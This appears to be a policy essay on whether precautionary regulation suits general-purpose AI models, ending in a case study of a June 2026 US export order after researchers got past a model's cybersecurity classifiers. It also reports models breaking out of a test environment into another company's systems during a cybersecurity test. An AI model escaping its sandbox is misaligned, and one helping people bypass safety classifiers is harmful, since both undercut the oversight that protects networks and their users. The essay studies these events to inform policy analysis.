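# Why general-purpose AI models strain precautionary regulation

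## What precaution requires and what a general-purpose model is

Precautionary regulation limits a product or activity because it could plausibly cause serious harm, before that harm has happened or been shown to be likely. Governments have applied it mostly to pollution, chemicals and genetically modified crops. Lawmakers now have to decide how far it suits general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into products that its developer never foresaw. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time.

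Precautionary rules normally restrict the thing that carries the hazard. If a regulator bans a toxic paint additive, paint makers look for another. But a frontier model that can help someone break into a computer also writes code, explains lab results and drafts letters, so a limit on the model affects all of that work too. How serious this problem is depends partly on what precaution requires, and partly on whether a rule applies to the company that trains the model, the person who uses it, or someone in between.

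### The three parts of a precautionary principle

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that the many versions of the principle share one structure, which Turner and Hartzell describe and apply in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Every version has a damage condition, which names the harm an activity might cause, a knowledge condition, which sets how good the evidence linking the activity to the harm has to be, and a remedy, which follows if both conditions hold. Most disputes about precaution are about how to specify these three parts.

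Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard weak version of the precautionary principle. Its damage condition is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", and its knowledge condition allows for evidence short of full scientific certainty. Its remedy only bars states from using the lack of certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. As Turner and Hartzell point out, someone who takes no precautions still conforms to the Rio wording, so long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

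*Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (Science and Environmental Health Network, 1998) sets out a stronger version. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on it at a three-day meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. Their statement requires precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, even where the science of cause and effect is incomplete. It also puts the burden of proving safety on whoever wants to carry on an activity, rather than making the public prove danger, and calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

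Who bears the burden of proof makes a large practical difference. Under the Rio Declaration, a regulator who wants to hold back an AI model still has to point to a serious threat. Under the Wingspread Statement, the developer would have to show that the model is harmless, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that when nobody can list all its uses.

Neither text settles how much evidence makes a threat. If the bar is very low, almost everything counts. If it is high, the principle stops working in exactly the conditions of uncertainty it was meant for. Manson examined the extreme case, which he named the catastrophe principle: the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to trigger the remedy. His objection was that the remedy might possibly cause a catastrophe too, so the principle counts equally against applying it. (The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's better-known complaint, that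 strong precaution forbids every option at once, is a close relative.)

The remedy slot is wider than the word "precaution" suggests. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of measure:

- Abstinence: do not carry on the activity.
- Prevention: make the harm less likely.
- Mitigation: make the harm smaller if it comes.
- Amelioration: repair the damage afterwards, under arrangements made in advance.

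AI companies have already acted on a precautionary principle of their own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes how several developers in 2025 could not exclude the possibility that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The damage condition was a weapon, and the knowledge condition was no stronger than "we cannot rule it out". The remedy was prevention rather than abstinence, since the developers released the models with extra safeguards. A precautionary restriction on a model therefore need not be a ban, and "should we be precautionary about AI?" is too coarse a question to answer. The European Commission expects precautionary measures to be proportionate to the level of protection sought.

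Some philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact decision rule. The usual candidate is maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a small example of what can go wrong. One option yields 7 or 6, depending on how the world turns out; the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 to use maximin only under four conditions:

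1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for frontier models. A country may care very little which paint additive it uses, but it probably cares a good deal about the gains these models could bring in software, medicine and research.

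### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely and how severe that harm is in actual conditions. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of water on the floor of a room, which is a slipping hazard to anyone walking through. A barrier across the doorway removes almost all of the risk because it keeps most people out, but the hazard remains because the water is just as slippery.

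Regulators can base a rule on either hazard or risk. Since 2011, European pesticide law has required a substance to pass certain hazard tests before any risk assessment begins. *The Risk Versus Hazard Debate* (Chakraborty, 2012) reports a panel in Oxford at which most of the argument favoured risk. Dave Bench, then chief scientist of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, said that confusing the two words leads people to think they must remove a hazard to reduce a risk, when controlling exposure is often enough. Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management, warned that hazard alone could justify banning petrol, cars and even computers. The House of Lords had considered the same question in a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that flew out of the ground and hit someone in the road. It held that a foreseeable injury was not enough for liability; the injury had to be sufficiently probable.

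The case for hazard-based rules is that information about real-world risk tends to arrive late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time scientists had established the link to lung disease. A regulator can test a substance for hazards in a laboratory without first knowing who will be exposed to it.

Tests of AI models mostly measure hazard, such as whether a model can find exploitable flaws in software. Whether anyone comes to harm depends on who can use the model, what else an attacker needs and how well the targets defend themselves, which are much harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues, for example, find it difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who want to build biological or chemical weapons.

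Safety regulators rank remedies in order of preference, with eliminating the hazard first. The Health and Safety Authority gives the example of leaded petrol. Once refiners removed the lead, petrol station attendants no longer risked chronic lead poisoning, and drivers still had petrol because the lead could be separated from the fuel. Much of the policy argument about AI depends on whether a dangerous capability can be removed from a model as cleanly, which is a technical question.

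### How a general-purpose model reaches people

Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and filter a very large body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, a process that adjusts its weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it) to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and no particular job. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

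Developers shape the base model through post-training. They may train it further on examples from one field, or reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct solution to a math problem. They also teach the model to refuse some requests.

Before most people can use a model, the developer or another company has to combine it with other parts to make a product, called a "system" in engineering and European law. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. Many products include a safety classifier, a smaller AI model that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those in a restricted domain.

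Outside companies can use a model in one of two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The developer can watch for abuse, change the safeguards or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, then run and modify the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Either way, other companies can build products on the model. A firm might sell a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model, and the chatbot's users may never know who developed that model.

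By contrast, a model built only to read chest X-rays takes in an image and returns a list of likely findings. A regulator can name its failures in advance, such as a missed tumour or a false alarm that leads to a needless biopsy, and test for them on old scans. If the results are bad, the regulator can keep the model out of hospitals, which lose only some help with X-rays. The January 2024 Brookings commentary *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* makes the same contrast with a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. Nobody would ask that model for medical advice or a ranking of local coffee shops.

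A general-purpose model has many uses even within a single field. The Brookings commentators use hiring as an example. An employer might use the model to score applications or summarise interviewers' notes, an applicant might use it to write a cover letter, and a former boss might use it to write a reference. Scoring applicants raises an obvious question about discrimination, while tidying up a cover letter mostly does not. An auditor who tests only the model cannot tell which of these uses it is being put to.

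A single-purpose model can also be built from a general-purpose one. A company could train a general-purpose model further on radiological images and sell the result to hospitals. The product would have one purpose, even though the original model was trained on a very broad range of data.

### Dual use and general purpose

"Dual use" has two meanings in this debate (Observer Research Foundation, 2024). In export control it refers to technology with both civilian and military applications, but in discussions of AI it increasingly refers to technology that can both benefit and harm people. The broader meaning is the useful one here for describing capabilities.

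Being dual-use is different from being general-purpose, though people often confuse the two. A gas centrifuge for uranium is dual-use because it can enrich fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. It does very little else, so few people would notice if governments restricted it tightly. A spreadsheet program is general-purpose but barely dual-use. Accountants, teachers and football clubs all use it, and although a fraudster can too, it adds little to what the fraudster could do anyway.

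Frontier models are both dual-use and general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that write working code also help to create malware, and that systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Regulators have handled dual use for decades with licences and inspections, and general purpose alone hardly gives them a problem. When a model has both properties, restricting it is tempting because of the possible harm, but a restriction would also block many legitimate uses that depend on the same capabilities.

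### Where a rule can attach

Suppose an engineer at a water utility pastes the program that controls the pumps into a coding assistant and asks it to find any flaw that would let an outsider take over. An intruder with a stolen copy of the program might send an identical request. A rule could apply at any of four points along the way.

**The developer.** Long before the request, a company decided to train a large model. A developer-level rule applies to a company because of its characteristics, such as its spending on AI research. The rule might require the company to manage dangers across everything it builds, including models it never sells.

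The **model** is the set of weights that training produces. A model-level rule applies because of the model's own properties, such as the computing power used to train it or its score on a test of finding software flaws. The rule might require tight security for the weights or delay their release. It takes effect before anyone types a request, so it affects the engineer and the intruder alike.

**The product.** A software firm rents access to the model, adds an interface and a safety classifier, and sells the package as a coding assistant. A rule on the product might require the firm to check who its customers are or keep records of suspicious requests. Such a rule can distinguish the engineer from the intruder only as well as the firm's checks do.

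When the assistant finds a flaw, the engineer repairs it, while the intruder uses it to shut down the pumps. A **use-level rule**, here the ordinary law against attacking computer networks, punishes only the intruder. No other rule on the list distinguishes between the two uses as precisely. But by then the pumps have stopped, and the police still have to find the intruder. Some use-level rules act earlier, such as a duty to audit hiring software before an employer relies on it, but they work best on people who intend to obey them.

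A single law can apply at several of these places. The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems, and under *Recital 97* a company that builds its own model into its own product must meet both. The model duties begin when the company places the model on the market, whether through an API, as a download or as a physical copy.

If a model's weights are open, the intruder can download it and run it at home without going through a software firm, so a rule on the product binds nobody. A model-level rule can still prevent this, but only if it takes effect before the developer publishes the weights. After that, the water utility has to rely on its own defences and on the law against attacking it, which still applies to the intruder.

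## The argument that restricting a hazardous model restricts nearly everything

The case against precautionary limits on general-purpose models mostly appears in pieces, in op-eds and letters to legislators. Put together, it has four premises:

1. The model has a hazardous capability, such as finding flaws that let an intruder into a computer network.
2. Nobody can cleanly separate that capability from beneficial ones.
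3. Precaution attaches to the thing that carries the hazard, which here is the model.
4. Almost all uses of the model are benign.

So a precautionary restriction forbids or burdens mostly benign uses.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it is weaker than many people who rely on it would like. It establishes only that a restriction would mostly affect benign uses, which does not settle whether the restriction is justified. Airports keep nearly all knives out of aircraft cabins, though almost every passenger with a pocketknife would use it harmlessly. To conclude that a model should not be restricted, the argument needs a fifth premise about how much the benign uses are worth and how bad the rare harmful ones could be.

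### Testing the premises

Whether a capability is hazardous depends on what people could do without the model. An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, defined hazardous capabilities this way. *On the Proposed California SB 1047* quotes the bill as covering capabilities that could enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The harms included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. On this definition, premise 1 can be true of a model at release and false a year later, once free models can do the same things, so evidence on how long a capability stays scarce matters here.

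Premise 1 is now hard to dispute for computer attacks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, during an in-house cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence for biological weapons is less direct, and rests largely on the fact that developers cannot rule out the danger.

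Premise 2 is a technical claim, and how far it holds may well depend on the subject. People who want help with a cover letter rarely need advanced virology, so a developer might be able to block that subject without affecting them much. But finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the user intends to repair it or exploit it. Experiments with filtered training data and safety classifiers test how far developers can separate harmful uses from harmless ones.

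Some uses can also be separated from a hazardous model without changing it, because people can do the same work with a different model. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, recommends that public agencies choose a narrow tool wherever they have the data, methods and expertise to build one. It also concedes that in many cases they will not, because the task is too new or the cost too high. A hospital with a good X-ray model would lose little if a frontier model went offline, but someone who uses a chatbot for twenty unrelated things has no set of narrow tools to fall back on.

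Premise 3 describes how precaution often works, but precaution can also work through rules on the developer, the product or the use. Governments do sometimes restrict the model itself, as with the June 2026 order that took two models offline. Critics of precaution often see this as the mistake. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk frameworks built on the principle were meant for older "big data" systems and suit generative models badly. It favors case-based rules for specific applications. But rejecting premise 3 also means giving up the argument's conclusion, because if precaution can act on applications, it need not burden every use of the model. The remaining issue is whether rules on uses or developers can stop the harms.

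The computer scientist and investor Andrew Ng stated premise 4 in Time in 2024, writing that the beneficial uses of AI vastly outnumber the problematic ones. Researchers have since published a lot of data on how people use chatbots.

### What people use chatbots for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. They had a language model sort each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no person read any of them. They then grouped the categories by topic. By the middle of 2025 the largest were:

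| Topic | Share of messages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | tutoring, how-to advice, fitness |
| Seeking information | 24% | facts, products, recipes |
| Writing | 24% | editing, emails, translation |
| Multimedia | just over 7% | making or analysing images |
| Technical help | about 5% | programming, mathematics |

Only 27% of messages in June 2025 were related to paid work. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up about a tenth of all messages over the whole period, more than twice the share for programming.

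Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on a small sample of Claude conversations collected every day. A classifier sorted Claude's output in ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, into more than 30 types. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) counted coursework separately, at 12% of Claude.ai conversations in February. Personal use was 42%, and work made up the rest.

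These figures fit premise 4 well enough, but they would be almost the same if a few hundred people were using the models to plan something terrible.

One reason is the categories. None of the 24 that Chatterji and colleagues used is for harmful requests, so an intruder who asks for help with a water utility's pump program would probably appear under "computer programming", next to the engineer. The study also leaves out accounts that OpenAI had banned and conversations that users had deleted, which is where one would look first for misuse. (It leaves out minors, business customers, people who were not logged in and people who had opted out of training, too.)

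Even a sample of 1.1 million messages is too small to rule out rare but serious misuse. ChatGPT's consumer plans received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If one in a million came from someone planning a serious attack, that would be about 2,600 messages a day, and the sample would contain roughly one of them. If a researcher had checked every sampled message for malice and found none, they still could not have ruled out 7,000 malicious messages a day at the usual 95% confidence level.

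A count of messages also treats a successful attack on a hospital network as equal to a request for a lasagne recipe. The Hugging Face incident would not appear in the count, because it happened inside OpenAI's own test, with no customer involved.

Outsiders can do little to fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data, and that the analyses they publish often address questions the companies chose themselves. The public datasets that other researchers can study freely over-represent casual use.

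The Claude data do help answer the narrower question of which benign uses would suffer if a government restricted only the most capable model. Opus, which Anthropic describes as its most capable option in that comparison, served only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations but 54% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Restricting Opus alone would have left most requests for recipes and emails unaffected but seriously disrupted programmers' work. That weakens premise 4 for everyday writing and strengthens it for software, the field where benign and dangerous work are hardest to tell apart.

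### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Cass Sunstein goes further than the argument so far by counting lost benefits as dangers in their own right, not just as something given up for safety. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) considers the strong form of precaution, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation itself nearly always carries a possible risk of that kind. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them, and a ban on nuclear power may mean more coal. The strong principle therefore forbids the regulation as well as the activity being regulated.

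Sunstein uses the example of arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, the older and looser American standard might have caused over 100 deaths a year. The stricter one would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. It could also cause deaths, because regulatory costs can leave people with less money, and people with less money tend to be less healthy. One low estimate is one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost. At that rate, $200 million in costs might lead to as many as 30 deaths. Sunstein does not endorse the estimate, but his argument requires only that such deaths be possible, because strong precaution applies to possible harms.

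The same reasoning applies easily to AI. If a regulator withholds a model that finds software flaws, intruders lose a tool, but so do engineers at a water utility, whose pumps may stay vulnerable for longer. Critics of AI regulation usually make a looser version of this argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of any consensus that it threatens human existence.

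Sunstein's argument is not enough to support McGinnis's conclusion that there is an overwhelming case against current regulation for existential risk. The paralysis objection counts equally against releasing the model. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that strong precaution leads "in no direction at all", so the objection doesn't support going ahead either. He also calls the weak version in the Rio Declaration unobjectionable and important. That version does refer to "cost-effective" measures, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that this is different from requiring a cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure reaches a given level of protection cheaply. It can be adopted without first showing that the protection is worth more in money than it costs, which would be very hard to show for a catastrophe of unknown probability.

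### Steel's reply

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that Sunstein's objection needs an answer and finds the common ones inadequate. One is that precaution should apply only above a minimum standard of evidence, but that fails whenever the evidence of the precaution's own side effects also meets the standard. Another is that regulators can use milder measures than bans, but these can also have harmful side effects, and if those are serious enough, the principle will recommend against the milder measures too.

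His own answer is a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that, among the precautions that pass this test, the less costly is better. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how he applies the test to climate change. Severe harm to many millions of people is a catastrophe, but an effective carbon tax, at an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, is not. A principle that requires governments to prevent catastrophes therefore avoids paralysis, because it recommends the tax without also recommending against it.

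The test gives different results for different benefits of AI. A principle might require governments to restrict any model for which there is some scientific evidence that it could help to kill thousands of people. One possible precaution is to take the model offline for everyone. Losing help with cover letters would not kill thousands of people, so that loss cannot make the precaution inconsistent, however many letters are affected. But thousands might die if hospitals and utilities lost the tool they use to find security flaws before attackers do. If the evidence for that danger is as good as the evidence for the original threat, this version of the principle cannot support a total shutdown, and the regulator has to look for another precaution. One candidate would be trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public cannot have.

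Cover letters become relevant again when we consider efficiency. If a safety classifier on virology gives as much protection as switching the model off, the classifier is the better precaution because it burdens everyone else less. Whether it does give as much protection is the question already raised by premise 2. Efficiency alone would always favour the least burdensome precaution that passes, however weak, so it presumably has to be combined with the rougher idea that a precaution should match the severity and plausibility of the threat.

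Steel's reply seems to meet the charge of paralysis, but it leaves much of the dispute to depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Neil Manson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objected that it never defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This is a practical problem for AI. A cyberattack that did $500 million of damage would have met the threshold in SB 1047. A delay in medical research might cause more deaths than the attack, spread over years and among people nobody could name, and somebody has to decide whether that is a catastrophe too.

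### Knives, word processors and hammers

People on every side of this dispute compare models to familiar tools. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, start with the knife, which is used by cooks, surgeons and campers, but also by murderers. Humanity would lose a great deal if governments banned every sharp object because some danger remained. They compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife with a virtually uncountable number of blades.

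Coglianese and Crum's survey of the rules on knives is more useful than the analogy. Criminal law punishes a stabbing, whatever the weapon. Airports restrict where people can carry knives, youth camps restrict them by age, and hospitals count their scalpels after an operation. The law on knives therefore mostly follows use and context, though many governments also restrict carrying certain kinds, such as switchblades, in public. Coglianese and Crum think regulators cannot know enough to prescribe how to build a model, but they still want regulators to make developers and users run serious risk management of their own.

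In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser. The maker of a browser cannot ensure that nobody does harm with it. If the law made makers liable for such harm, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to produce general-purpose tools. He wanted California to regulate high-risk applications in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

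He is right that no developer can guarantee that a model will never do harm, but safety law rarely asks for a guarantee. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers*, pointed to cars and electrical appliances, whose makers have to meet safety rules. A carmaker has to fit working brakes even though it cannot stop a customer from driving into a crowd. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the bill's opponents misdescribed, among other things, the level of confidence in safety it demanded. Cars also show that a rule on an object need not burden every use of it much, since requiring brakes does not stop anyone from driving to work.

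The word processor is a weak comparison for a different reason. It brings a terrorist hardly any closer to a weapon than a pencil does. It would not meet the test in SB 1047, because the harm would be about as difficult to cause without it. A model that met the test would, unlike a word processor, make the harm easier to cause, which is what worried the bill's supporters.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, responded to a similar argument comparing models to hammers after Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting general-purpose models from the EU's AI Act. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) likened the hammer argument to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. The institute agreed that people are an essential part of the harm, but argued that limits on developing and distributing a technology can reduce the harm whoever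 ends up with it. It added that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or weapons, and that a developer's choices about data and design affect every product built on the model.

Gun restrictions show that rules on an object can work. They are much weaker evidence that such rules sacrifice few benefits, because guns have few uses and restricting them does not also deprive people of tools such as spreadsheets. The hammer comparison has the opposite flaw, since hammers have many good uses but one person with a hammer cannot do very much damage.

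A fair comparison would have to share both features, wide benign use and a large addition to the harm one person can do. It would also have to match how the model works and who controls it. Unlike a knife, a model can supply skill that the user lacks. The developer of a hosted model also handles every request and can refuse it, whereas a knife maker loses control at the sale. An open-weight model is more like the knife in this respect. Some models now act over many steps without instructions for each. Coglianese and Crum extend their own analogy to such models by describing a knife that sharpens its own blade and changes its shape to suit the job, and they remark that such a knife would seem closer to a living creature than to a tool.

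They suggest in a footnote that anyone who sees AI as an agent should compare it to an expert who performs many different tasks. That may be the closest of these comparisons. A chemist can teach, test drinking water and help to develop medicines, and can refuse to help a stranger make nerve gas, so nobody proposes to ban chemists. But a chemist who misjudges a stranger makes one mistake, while a hosted model with the same weakness may repeat it for any of its hundreds of millions of users who finds the right wording.

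## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government acted on a worry of this kind, after learning that users could get past some of the safeguards on a new public model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safety classifiers that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests and many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work, through its Project Glasswing programme.

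On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without a government licence, and that night Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that by several accounts the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

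### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had said repeatedly that its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the first of them, released to selected companies in April, could find unknown flaws in code that experts had studied for decades, then combine them into working attacks without help. The public release of Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several outside groups had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour.

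Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned it during a call about something else, but the sources in Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026) say that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

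The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow. Officials urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but he did not. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

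Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, although the letter did not explicitly order a shutdown. Lutnick may well have intended this. When Amodei told him that the company could not keep the model available under such a rule, he replied "That's the point", according to a reporter's post reproduced in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*.

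### The case for acting that Friday

Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the facts behind that judgment. But *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown that is sceptical of much of the order, accepts that public knowledge of the models' offensive abilities gave the risk a factual basis.

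The argument for acting quickly is stronger than it appeared in the letter. Anthropic itself said that its safeguards made it acceptable to give the public a model this good at hacking, and outside researchers had got past some of them within days. On 12 June officials could not know how much further the next person would get. Waiting risked an irreversible attack on a bank or a power grid, whereas if the order proved mistaken, Anthropic could switch the model back on because it ran on computers the company controlled.

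An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That aim is more limited and more achievable than keeping the capability out of the world for good. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, had little sympathy for the company. He wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

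In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. This defence is slightly awkward because Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

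### How dangerous was the bypass?

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If Anthropic's findings are right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get easily.

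Anthropic had a lot to gain from this finding. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its first statement, on 12 June, had also mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and left out the demonstration code. So it matters that outsiders who saw the research mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, also reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems*. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar said in Sy and Hudgins's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*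 that many experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted.

Administration officials described a much worse problem, saying that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". They may have had evidence that they could not publish, but the public evidence supports Anthropic's description of the bypass.

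The finding about weaker models does not fully resolve the government's concern. Even if a bypass exposed nothing dangerous, the government should still ask whether the same method would expose something that is. Anthropic says it deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone could get past some of the blocks without reaching anything dangerous. That explanation seems plausible, and the thousands of hours of testing that had found no universal jailbreak support it, but it is hard for a government to verify quickly.

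### Disagreement about the motive

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order was based partly on officials' suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the evidence for this suspicion was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

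The administration also had an older grievance. It had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, say that this damaged trust, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

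Other people thought the order came from a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied any connection. Nolan reports his account that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that both sides may be telling the truth as they saw it, because officials thought they had been pleading for hours while the company heard a sudden deadline with no explanation.

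### Who lost what

Anthropic complained that the government had forced it to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That figure counts everyone who could use Fable 5, however little they needed it. The model was three days old, and Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, so someone who wanted a cover letter on 13 June could still get a good one. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown, but most of them could presumably go back to something nearly as good.

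People who defend computer networks lost more. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The order may even have hurt the NSA. Defense One (2026) relays an official's remark that the agency's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their access came through Project Glasswing. This kind of side effect matters for Daniel Steel's consistency test, because a precaution against cyberattacks that takes away the best tool for preventing them may cause some of the harm it is supposed to avert.

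### The settlement

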